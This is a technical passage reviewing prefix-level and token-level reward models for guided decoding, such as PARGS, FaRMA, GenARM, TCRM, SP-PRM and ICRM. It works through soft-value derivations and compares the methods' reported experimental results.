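Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix. Neither PARGS nor Controlled Decoding has this guarantee. However, the proof allows ties, which may be common. A prefix's score is that of its best possible completion, so a mistake that later text can repair hardly lowers it. For example, a response that begins "Sydney" can continue "is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra", which may score almost as well as the best answer.

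Another problem is that the network's errors inflate the maximum. The preference data contain few of the possible next tokens after any given prefix, so most of the scores being compared are based on little data. If 100 next tokens are equally good and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of their scores is 2.5 points too high on average. Training then copies this inflated score to the prefix before it.

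### The value that fits the KL penalty

For the RLHF objective, the right value follows from the next-token rule for the target distribution. That rule multiplies each token's reference probability by W(prefix + v) / W(prefix), where W is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations. Define the soft value as

V(prefix) = β · log W(prefix) = β · log E[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ]

The rule then becomes

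π_opt(v | x, prefix) = π_ref(v | x, prefix) · exp( ( V(prefix + v) − V(prefix) ) / β )

This has the same form as the rule in ARGS and Controlled Decoding, since V(prefix) is the same for all candidates. When V is the soft value, the rule samples exactly from the distribution that RLHF is meant to produce.

Working backwards from the end of a response shows what the soft value measures. For a complete response, it equals the reward. One token earlier, a policy must choose probabilities q for the next token so as to maximise

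sum over v of q(v) · V(prefix + v) − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF problem again, with tokens in place of responses. Its solution is the rule above, and the maximum it reaches is

β · log( sum over v of π_ref(v | x, prefix) · exp( V(prefix + v)/β ) )

W(prefix) is the average of W(prefix + v) over the next tokens, so this maximum equals V(prefix). The same step works for each earlier token. The soft value is therefore the highest value of expected score minus remaining KL penalty that any policy can achieve from the prefix.

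The best continuation and the expected score are its two extremes. Let r_max be the highest score that a continuation can reach, and p the probability that the reference model reaches it. Taking r_max out of the logarithm gives

V(prefix) = r_max + β · log E[ exp( (r − r_max)/β ) ]

The expectation lies between p and 1, so V lies between r_max − β · log(1/p) and r_max, the score of the best continuation. As β goes to 0, the lower bound approaches r_max, and so does V. For prefix A at β = 1, V is almost exactly 6 − log 2, or about 5.3.

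When β is large, r/β is small, and expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

V(prefix) ≈ E[r] + Var(r) / (2β)

The second term vanishes as β grows, which leaves the expected score. Prefix A has a variance of 36, so at β = 10 the approximation gives 1.8, close to the exact 1.7. A and B have equal soft values when β is about 3. A is better at lower β, where the chance of a 6 is worth the penalty for steering towards it, but B's certain 4 is better at higher β.

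The next table shows how much choosing the wrong value lowers the objective that RLHF maximises. It assumes that the reference model picks A and B equally often and that every policy chooses the ending by the exact rule once it reaches A.

| Value used to choose between A and B | Share of A, β = 1 | Objective, β = 1 | Share of A, β = 10 | Objective, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference probabilities) | 50% | 4.65 | 50% | 2.85 |
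| Expected score | 2% | 3.42 | 40% | 2.88 |
| Best continuation | 88% | 4.82 | 55% | 2.69 |
| Soft value | 79% | 4.85 | 44% | 2.92 |

Leaving this choice to the reference model works better than using the expected score at β = 1 or the best continuation's score at β = 10.

The soft value is harder to learn than the expected score. A network could learn W from rollouts, but these estimates are often poor at small β. It could also learn W from the recursion over next tokens, as CD-Q does with a plain average. A soft-value scorer trained for one β is wrong for another, whereas the expected score does not change with β. Rashid and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Stephen Zhao and colleagues that learns a function for each prefix length, so that steering approximately reproduces the RLHF policy.

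Rearranging the next-token rule shows how to compute the change in soft value when a token v is added, using the optimal policy: V(prefix + v) − V(prefix) = β log(π_opt(v | prefix) / π_ref(v | prefix)). The token rewards that RTO takes from a DPO model therefore estimate changes in soft value, as long as DPO training came close to the optimum.

### Whether the value should depend on the reference model

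Rashid and colleagues argue that a value function should not depend on the reference model, because the goal is to improve that model. A prefix should not get a low value only because a mediocre model tends to complete it badly.

This is a fair objection to the expected score, which assumes that the unsteered model generates the rest of the response. It does not apply to the soft value, which assumes that the best policy generates the rest and depends on the reference model only through the KL penalty. Suppose the best continuation scores 6, the reference model generates it one time in a million, and all other continuations score 0. A policy that always generated the best continuation would have a KL divergence of 13.8 from the reference model. At β = 1, the penalty is 13.8 points, which is more than the 6 points gained, and the soft value is only 0.0004. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.4 points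 and the soft value is 4.6. The best-continuation value is 6 in both cases.

FaRMA's generation rule adds the reward to the log of the reference model's probability, so it penalises an unlikely next token. But its value leaves out the same penalty for every later token. The claim would be right if there were no penalty, but then the reference model should not appear in the generation rule either.

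The penalty also has a practical purpose. The highest-scoring of all possible continuations may well be a string that exploits the reward model's errors. A value weighted by the reference model's probabilities gives such strings little influence unless β is very small.

In the PARGS experiments, the weights on the reward correspond to a β between 0.5 and 1. In this range, the soft value of prefix A is 5.3 to 5.7, much closer to the reward of the best continuation than to the expected reward. If good endings are fairly likely, FaRMA's maximum can therefore approximate the soft value better than the expectation does at the settings developers use. The two-prefix example does not show how often this happens with real text.

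If a scorer did not depend on the reference model, a developer could train it once and use it with many language models. FaRMA only partly allows this, because its scores refer to the tokens of one vocabulary. The expected score may also transfer between models better than its definition suggests. Mudgal and colleagues trained a CD-Q scorer for Google's smallest PaLM 2 model and used it with two larger ones without retraining. It did about as well as best-of-N on both response length and helpfulness. However, the models belong to one family, so their continuations may be unusually similar.

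### What the experiments found

Mudgal and colleagues used Controlled Decoding to choose either single tokens or blocks of 32 tokens. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing blocks with CD-Q from six candidates each matched best-of-50 in length and divergence. However, length is easy to measure without error. With a learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing single tokens gave little improvement. Choosing blocks helped considerably but did not match best-of-N, and it did not match it on summaries either.

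The prefix scorers' lower accuracy may explain part of this gap. On complete responses from the test set, where nothing was left to predict, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred response 70.9% of the time, while the two prefix scorers trained from it did so about 63% of the time. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the drop.

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with other methods on summaries of Reddit posts, on helpful and harmless dialogue, and on UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, measured the average reward over 100 prompts:

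| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS 73% of the time. In dialogue, the differences between PARGS, ARGS and Controlled Decoding were not statistically significant. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to DPO in only 27% of the dialogue comparisons, and 14% were ties. PARGS won 36% of its comparisons with best-of-10 in dialogue and 29% on UltraFeedback, and lost more than half in both.

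However, best-of-10 used more computation than PARGS. The team estimates that it takes ten times as much as ordinary sampling. PARGS takes 5.3 times as much with the summary models but only about 1.5 times as much in dialogue, where the reward model is a twentieth of the language model's size. In dialogue, best-of-2 would have been closer to PARGS in computation.

The FaRMA experiments used Llama 3.2 1B for summaries and Pythia 2.8B for dialogue. The table shows the total time for all the test prompts, 100 for summaries and 50 for dialogue, and the average number of language-model and reward-model calls per response.

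| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes | Calls | Reward, dialogue | Minutes | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k sampling | 0.98 | 2 | not given | 1.18 | 2 | not given |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 663 | 1.24 | 27 | 698 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 657 | 1.41 | 26 | 790 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 642 | 1.63 | 31 | 845 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 338 | 1.92 | 20 | 438 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 107 | 1.80 | 5 | 180 |
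| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | not given | 1.73 | 2 | not given |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | not given | 1.92 | 2 | not given |

FaRMA's clearest advantage is its speed. It was about six times as fast as PARGS on both tasks because it scores all candidates in one call. The rewards have standard errors of 0.12 to 0.22, so FaRMA's lead in reward over PARGS is about two standard errors on summaries and well within the noise in dialogue. CARDS and PPO scored slightly higher than FaRMA in dialogue, as did DPO on summaries, but these differences are also within the noise.

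FaRMA differs from the other methods in both its definition of value and its architecture, so the results cannot show that the maximum is a better definition than the expectation. They also don't show that a well-defined value is enough. ARGS, whose prefix scores have no guaranteed meaning, had a higher average reward than Controlled Decoding on all five tasks in the two tables. However, the same research group ran both sets of experiments to test its own methods, and Controlled Decoding might do better with more tuning.

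Rashid and colleagues left best-of-N out of the FaRMA evaluation because CARDS had beaten it in earlier work. This is a serious omission, given how well best-of-10 did against PARGS. Generating and scoring ten summaries of about 55 tokens each would take about 550 language-model calls and ten reward-model calls. That is about five times FaRMA's total, but fewer calls than PARGS needs.

With a stricter threshold and more time, CARDS could also reach much higher rewards, scoring 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes and 2.81 in dialogue in 50 minutes. But a high reward did not always mean a good answer. In one of the paper's samples, CARDS answers a question about how to be morally good with a passage about an HIV protein. FaRMA's sample summary contradicts itself about which partner suggests the plans.

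In these experiments, steering with FaRMA took more processor time to train than DPO for summaries, dialogue and UltraFeedback. For summaries, FaRMA took 70 minutes on four graphics processors. DPO took 150 minutes on one processor of the same type, which is about half as much processor time. The DPO runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For a developer with one language model and one fixed reward, DPO therefore needed less processor time to train, and it also ran faster on all three tasks, with rewards about as high as FaRMA's.

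## Reward models that give every token a score

A reward model trained on pairs of complete responses can also learn to score every token. One way is to write the reward as a sum with one term per token, so that the Bradley-Terry loss depends on every token's score. Another is to keep the usual scalar head and add a loss at the tokens before the last one. Both methods use preference labels that developers already have.

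### Rewards built from token probabilities

DPO's reward is already a sum of per-token terms, each a log-ratio of probabilities. Adding the terms up to any point gives a score for the prefix. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, argue in *From r to Q\** (2024) that a language model trained this way is also a Q-function, which predicts how well a response will turn out after each possible next token. ImplicitPRM, published by Lifan Yuan and colleagues the same year, uses these prefix scores to judge the steps of a solution, although it is trained only on labels for whole solutions.

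With this reward, each update raises the log-probability of every token in the winning response and lowers that of every token in the losing one, with equal weight. A single pair doesn't show which tokens made the response win, but over many pairs, a phrase that occurs mostly in winning responses gains probability. Repeated movements similarly let Christiano and colleagues learn a reward for each time step.

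Nikulkov trained ImplicitPRM on the same Skywork pairs as his ordinary reward models. Given only the first half of each response, it picked the preferred one 74% to 80% of the time, while most of the ordinary models were close to chance. However, it was less accurate than the ordinary models on complete responses, by 5.7 points with the smallest Qwen3 model and 10.9 points with the largest. On RewardBench 2, the 32B version scored 52.0 and the ordinary model 73.4. Some of this loss may come from the training settings. Nikulkov found DPO training unstable in the software he used for the other models, so he trained ImplicitPRM with a different program and a learning rate 20 times lower.

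### GenARM and its next-token rule

Xu and colleagues leave the reference model out of the reward. Their method, GenARM, trains a language model π_r and uses its log-probability as the score:

r(x, y) = β_r · sum over t of log π_r(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the usual −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ), and β_r is a constant, 0.05 in the dialogue experiments. To generate text, the program combines π_r with the frozen model at each token:

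π(v | x, prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | x, prefix) · π_r(v | x, prefix)^w

The exponent w sets the strength of the steering and equals β_r/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues used w = 1 for dialogue, which corresponds to β = 0.05.

One pass through each model scores every token in the vocabulary. Generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds on one processor, slightly less than ARGS needed. Training took 4% longer than training an ordinary reward model of the same size.

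Xu and colleagues prove that the new form costs nothing in expressiveness. Take any reward function r and set β_r = 1. Subtract from every score the offset

c(x) = log( sum over all responses z of exp( r(x, z) ) )

The exponentials of the new scores add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over complete responses, which a language model can represent. (The sum is finite if responses have a maximum length.) The offset changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the best policy under the KL penalty. So for any set of preferences that an ordinary reward model can express, there is a π_r that expresses it too, and Xu and colleagues show that there is only one.

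### Why correct preferences do not make the token scores correct

The proof concerns complete responses, but the program samples tokens. To see what a token's score means, let U(prefix) be the log of the sum of exp(r(x, y)) over all complete responses that start with the prefix. Then

log π_r(v | x, prefix) = U(prefix + v) − U(prefix)

This resembles the change in soft value that the best policy requires, but the soft value weights each ending by its probability under the reference model, while U weights all possible endings equally.

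The difference can reverse a choice. In the earlier example, prefix A's endings score 6 or −6 with equal probability, and prefix B's always score 4. The reference model picks A and B equally often, and β, β_r and w are all 1. The best policy picks A 79% of the time. If B has a single ending, GenARM's rule picks A 88% of the time. If B instead has 100 equally likely endings that all score 4, the best policy still picks A 79% of the time, because the average after B has not changed. GenARM's rule then picks A only 7% of the time, because B's endings together now count 100 times as much.

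In both cases, π_r predicts every preference between complete responses perfectly. Sampling whole responses in proportion to π_ref(y | x) · π_r(y | x) would also give A its 79%. The error arises because the program rescales the probabilities at each token without accounting for which endings are likely.

Xu and colleagues cite a result that supports this reading. Under one model of human preference, log π_r is the advantage function of a maximum-entropy problem, which rewards varied output instead of penalising departures from a particular reference model. They present this independence from a reference model as a strength, since one reward model can guide several language models, while DPO ties its reward to the reference model used in training. But the right score for a next token depends on which model generates the rest of the response, so scores that don't take that model into account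 cannot be exactly right for all of them.

With real data, most possible endings never occur in a training pair, so the labels provide little information about them and the scores depend heavily on the model that training started from. In the dialogue experiments, π_r started as a copy of the model it would later guide. Guiding with an untrained copy at w = 1 would square that model's probabilities, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. This makes likely tokens even more likely, and part of GenARM's benefit may come from this sharpening. A comparison with an untrained copy would separate the effect of sharpening from that of preference training.

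Leaving out the reference model also makes the score depend on length before training begins. If π_r gives each token an average log-probability of −1, 100 extra tokens lower the score by 5 points at β_r = 0.05. Training has to undo this bias toward short answers when people prefer longer ones. DPO's reward starts without this bias because its ratio is 1 for every token before training, so each token adds 0 to the score.

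### How well GenARM works

On 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 rated GenARM's answers better than those of a DPO model 51.4% of the time, counting ties as half. GenARM's win rate was about 69% against both ARGS and Transfer-Q, and 57% against CARDS. The sampling error is about three points, so GenARM and DPO were indistinguishable and the lead over CARDS was modest.

A small reward model can also guide a large language model. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter π_r to steer Tulu 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Steering closed more than 70% of the gap between the 70B model and its DPO version when GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the smallest Tulu 2 model. It closed about half of the gap, or over 60% after adjusting for length, when the comparison was with GPT-4's own answers.

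In direct comparisons, GenARM's answers beat best-of-16's at every model size. But against GPT-4's answers, best-of-16 had the higher length-adjusted win rate and surpassed even the 70B DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's much shorter answers, which benefit from the adjustment. GenARM's advantage in computation is clearer, since the large model has to generate 16 responses for best-of-16.

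### One reward model for several preferences

GenARM can balance several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by training one reward model for each and giving each its own exponent. With k qualities, every token then needs a pass through k reward models. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with one model that takes the user's weighting of the qualities as an input. It adds a product B · W · A to each weight matrix of the network, where B and A are thin matrices of rank r and W is a small r × r matrix. Part of W depends on the user's weighting, so changing the balance requires changing only a few numbers. GenARM's reward models are trained separately, and Lin and colleagues argue that their combined scores can therefore miss the balance the user asked for.

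Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM can still mix up the features of different preferences. Their model extracts one set of shared features, then scales and shifts them according to the requested balance of preferences. On a safety task, they report an 18.5% gain in hypervolume, a measure of the trade-offs a method can reach, and a 30.2% gain in how closely the results follow the user's weights. Neither PARM nor UniARM changes GenARM's next-token rule, so both keep its dependence on the number of possible endings.

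### Training every prefix to predict the final score

Nikulkov keeps the ordinary scalar head and changes the loss. His method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), aims to make each intermediate score an expectation:

r(x, prefix) = E[ r(x, y) | x, prefix ]

Two extra terms push the model towards this. For a response of n tokens, with rₖ as the score after token k, they are

lookahead = sum over k < n of ( rₖ − rₙ )²

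smoothness = sum over k < n of ( rₖ − rₖ₊₁ )²

The total loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus 0.01 times the lookahead term and 0.1 times the smoothness term for each response in the pair. In every bracket, training treats the later score as a fixed target and changes only the earlier one.

To see why the lookahead term leads to an expectation, consider one prefix with score f. Let m be the average final score of all the responses that share it. The average squared error is then

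E[ (f − rₙ)² ] = Var(rₙ) + (f − m)²

Only the second part depends on f, and it is smallest when f = m. If half the responses that begin "The capital of Australia is" score 1.2 and half score 0.4, the best score for the prefix is 0.8.

The smoothness term reaches the same result one token at a time, working back from the end. It uses the same relation between neighbouring prefixes as CD-Q. If training could also move the later scores, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so the targets would depend on the past as well as the future.

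Both terms correspond to standard ways of training a critic, which Mudgal and colleagues also used for their prefix scorers, but TCRM needs neither a second network nor new responses. Its expectation therefore assumes that the rest of the response resembles the training data, whoever wrote it. A long prefix usually occurs only once in the training data, so the network can learn an average only by generalising from similar prefixes.

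The next table compares TCRM with ImplicitPRM and TC-λ, a method for text classifiers that Nikulkov adapted to preference pairs. TC-λ trains each score towards a weighted mix of later scores.

| Base model | Complete responses, ImplicitPRM | Complete responses, TCRM | First halves, ImplicitPRM | First halves, TC-λ | First halves, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 78.2% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
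| Qwen3 1.7B | 79.8% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 78.0% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.4% | 93.6% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.6% | 93.6% | 78.3% | not tested | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 92.5% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 84.7% |

TCRM stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary reward model on complete responses at every size. On the first halves of responses, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% with the 32B model but only from 52.3% to 57.6% with the 1.7B model. ImplicitPRM was much better than TCRM on first halves with the two smallest models.

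The improvement with size is uneven, and size may not be its only cause. Nikulkov used the same weights for the extra terms for every model, but he halved the batch size for the 14B and 32B models, so they received twice as many updates from the same data. This change coincides with the jump from 74.3% to 88.7% between the 8B and 14B models. But a larger jump, from 57.6% to 78.1%, occurs between the 1.7B and 4B models, which had the same batch size.

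In experiments with Llama, the lookahead term alone, at a weight of 0.01, raised middle-token accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% with no loss of final accuracy. The smoothness term alone raised middle-token accuracy to 82.1%, but only at a weight of 3, where final accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 91.5%. Setting either weight too high seriously harms accuracy. With a lookahead weight of 1, final accuracy fell to 72.8%.

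Nikulkov's figures go against the reason he gives for fixing the targets, which is that final accuracy otherwise falls faster as the weight on the lookahead term grows. At a weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3% with fixed targets and 90.8% without them, and it was also higher without them at every larger weight. The mathematical reason for fixing the targets still holds, but these experiments do not show a practical benefit.

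### Whether the scores are really expectations

The scores look sensible in individual examples. Nikulkov gave a model a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8. Its score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, while the ordinary model's score jumped about throughout.

He also tested the expectation property directly. The average squared error of the intermediate scores shrinks as the prefix gets longer, as it should. Early scores are too low for winning responses and too high for losing ones, and both errors shrink towards the end of the response. Even an exact expectation would show this pattern, because an early prefix is not enough to tell which response will win.

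A correlation test gives stronger evidence against treating the scores as true expectations. If a score is a true expectation, neither the prefix nor the score can predict the remaining error. Nikulkov found that the error correlates positively with the current score. High scores should have been higher and low scores lower, so the model does not use all the information in the prefix. He concludes that the property holds only approximately. This test is also imperfect, because he ran it separately on winning and losing responses, and which response wins depends on text after the prefix.

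### Finding errors and replacing the critic

If prefix scores track quality, they should fall where a solution goes wrong. Nikulkov trained a Llama-based TCRM on the mathematics data used for ImplicitPRM, with labels only for final answers, and tested it on ProcessBench:

| Model, all based on Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
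| ImplicitPRM, no reference model | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| ABC | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| TCRM, mathematics data | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| TCRM, Skywork pairs | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |

TCRM has the highest average, but its 1.7-point lead over ImplicitPRM comes mostly from OlympiadBench. On Omni-MATH, ImplicitPRM without its reference model scores over eight points higher than TCRM. Nikulkov chose each model's threshold and scoring rule by its results on GSM8K, so the GSM8K figures are optimistic. TCRM beat several older open models trained with step labels but remained more than 30 points behind the best one.

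A model that predicts its own final score can also replace PPO's critic. Nikulkov tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy. Using one frozen TCRM as both reward model and critic cut peak memory by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and shortened each training step by 19%. Adding a small trainable adapter for the critic saved as much memory but made each step 2% slower.

Gemini 3 Pro compared the resulting policies' answers to 1,000 prompts. It chose the answer from the policy trained with TCRM 33.7% of the time and the one from the ordinary policy 34.3%. The remaining comparisons were ties or depended on the order of the answers. This test used the version with the adapter. The evidence for the frozen critic, the version that saves time, is that a separate reward model gave its policy similar scores.

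The PPO settings also made the critic's task easy. Nikulkov used λ = 1, where the critic supplies only a baseline, so its errors add noise but don't bias the updates. With the more common 0.95, errors in a frozen critic would also bias the updates. He applied the KL penalty as a separate loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the critic didn't have to predict future penalties.

TCRM is also accurate from the first step, while an ordinary critic needed 20 to 30 steps to catch up. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while the critic learned did not help, because it wasted the data from those steps.

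### Filtering cut-off pairs

SP-PRM, the method in *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), cuts both responses in a pair, as PARGS does, but filters the results. It cuts each pair at an average of five random lengths. A second reward model, trained on complete responses, scores the two prefixes at each length. If the rejected response's prefix scores higher, SP-PRM discards that pair of prefixes. Otherwise, it weights the pair by 1/H, where H is the entropy of the second model's predicted preference, so more confident comparisons count more. A score gap of 0.8 gives a weight of 1.6, and a gap of 3 gives 5.2.

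The paper aims for score consistency, meaning that at every length, the prefix of the better of two responses must score at least as high as the prefix of the other. Xie and colleagues prove that a reward model with this property can guide a search to the best response. But the property is too strong to be fully useful. Suppose that the best and worst answers to a question both begin with "Canberra" and a middling one begins with "Australia's". Consistency then requires "Canberra" to score at least as high as "Australia's" but no higher, so the two must tie. The search can then take either word, and the proof overlooks this case.

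The filter relies on an ordinary reward model's scores for prefixes, although its training does not determine them. Xie and colleagues defend this with measurements on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. At every length they tested, reward models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 more than 65% of the time about which prefix was better. The language models' judgments of prefixes matched the final labels less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. The 5-token figure can fall below half because the language models could also declare a tie, and many five-token openings are nearly identical.

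SP-PRM training improved accuracy on partial responses only slightly. Ordinary reward models picked the winner 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, while the best model trained with SP-PRM reached 64.7% after 50. The training had a larger effect on generated answers. The next table gives the percentage of guided answers from Llama 3 8B that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the model's unguided ones. The chunk search extends eight partial responses by 30 tokens at a time.

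| Search method | Ordinary reward model | Cut pairs, no filter | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 52.7 | 47.7 | 55.3 |
| Chunk search | 66.0 | 62.0 | 70.3 |
| CARDS | 65.7 | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 75.0 |

Training on cut pairs without the filter gave worse results than the ordinary reward model in every case. This conflicts with the gains that Rashid and colleagues report for PARGS on summaries, and suggests that inherited labels can do harm when openings reveal little. With the filter, SP-PRM improved every method. But it helped best-of-64 as much as the chunk search, and better prefix scores cannot explain the best-of-64 gain because that method scores only complete responses. The gain may come from the additional training or from what the larger second reward model passed on through the filter.

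### Linking neighbouring tokens

*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's token probabilities to decide which neighbouring scores should agree. If a prefix's value is its expected chance of success, adding a token with probability p can change that value by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 99% should therefore hardly change the score, while an unlikely one may change it a lot.

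ICRM gives each prefix the label of its full response and trains the score to predict that label. It weights each prediction by the probability of the token between its prefix and a neighbouring one, multiplied by the confidence in the correct label at that neighbour. If that confidence is 0.7, a token with probability 0.9 gives a weight of 0.63, and one with probability 0.05 gives 0.035. This loss is a tenth of the total, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the rest.

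With Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs, ICRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%, but each training step took 5.4 seconds instead of 4.6. Removing the token probabilities, the method's central idea, lowered accuracy only to 75.2%, while removing the neighbours' confidence lowered it to 73.5%.

Zhou and colleagues report no accuracy on partial responses, but one experiment comes close to measuring it. They scored complete responses by a weighted average over all tokens, where each token's weight was 0.9 times the next token's, so roughly the last ten tokens dominate. With Llama 3 8B, this lowered the comparison model's RewardBench accuracy from 86.3% to 76.0%, while ICRM's stayed at about 87%. ICRM's scores are therefore meaningful somewhat before the end of the response, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are meaningful as early as halfway through.

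### The methods compared

The developers tested these methods on different data, so the only directly comparable figures in the next table are those for ImplicitPRM and TCRM, which both come from Nikulkov's 32B models.

| Method | Extra data | Extra computation | Accuracy on complete responses | Accuracy on partial responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | None | Reference model's probabilities | 82.6%; ordinary model 93.5% | 78.3% at half length |
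| GenARM | None | 4% more training time | Not reported | Not reported |
| TCRM | None | Two loss terms, no extra network | 93.6%; ordinary model 93.5% | 88.9% at half length |
| SP-PRM | About five cut pairs per original pair | Second reward model to filter them | Not reported | Up to 64.7% at 50 tokens |
| ICRM | None | Language model's probabilities; 17% more time per step | 75.8%; comparison model 73.0% | Not reported |

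TCRM has the best evidence for a developer with a large base model. It needs no new labels and keeps its accuracy on complete responses. The choice is harder for a model of about a billion parameters, because ImplicitPRM scores the first halves of responses far better but loses six or seven points on complete responses.

### Quality or style

A middle-token accuracy of 88.9% may mean that the reward model can tell early whether an answer will be good, or that it recognises which language model wrote the answer. Zhou and colleagues note that the Skywork pairs come from several language models. If one of these wins most of its comparisons, the reward model can identify the likely winner within a few lines from its formatting and phrasing, whether or not the answer turns out to be correct.

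Length could help in the same way. Nikulkov, like Qi and colleagues, cuts each response at a percentage of its own length, so the longer response stays longer. SP-PRM cuts both responses after the same number of tokens, which removes most of that clue.

Nikulkov's tests across datasets give some information. He trained Llama-based TCRMs on three datasets and tested each on all three:

| Tested on | Trained on | Complete responses | First halves |
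|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Skywork | 62.6% | 58.0% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 81.9% | 76.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | 75.4% | 71.1% |
| Skywork | Skywork | 92.1% | 84.6% |

The change of dataset reduced the accuracy of first-half scores about as much as that of final scores. On HH-RLHF, the Skywork model's lead over guessing was 56% as large as the other model's on complete responses and 50% as large on first halves. On UltraFeedback, it was about 80% as large on both. If first-half scores relied mainly on habits peculiar to the Skywork pairs, their accuracy should have fallen more than that of the final scores. The intermediate scores therefore seem to rest on much the same features as the final ones. This does not rule out that they rely on style, since the final scores may do so too, and some habits of popular language models occur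 in more than one dataset.

The Llama model trained on Skywork pairs picked the winner from the first halves of responses about 85% of the time, but it averaged only 23.7 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. Training on mathematics nearly doubled that score. Part of the difference comes from the change of subject, but high accuracy at the middle token of chat answers does not mean that a model's score will fall when an error appears.

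Pairs in which the same language model wrote both responses would give a better test, because the writer's identity could not predict the winner. Zhou and colleagues built suitable data by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four solutions to each mathematics problem in a set and labelling the solutions by their final answers. They trained reward models on these solutions but tested them only on complete responses.
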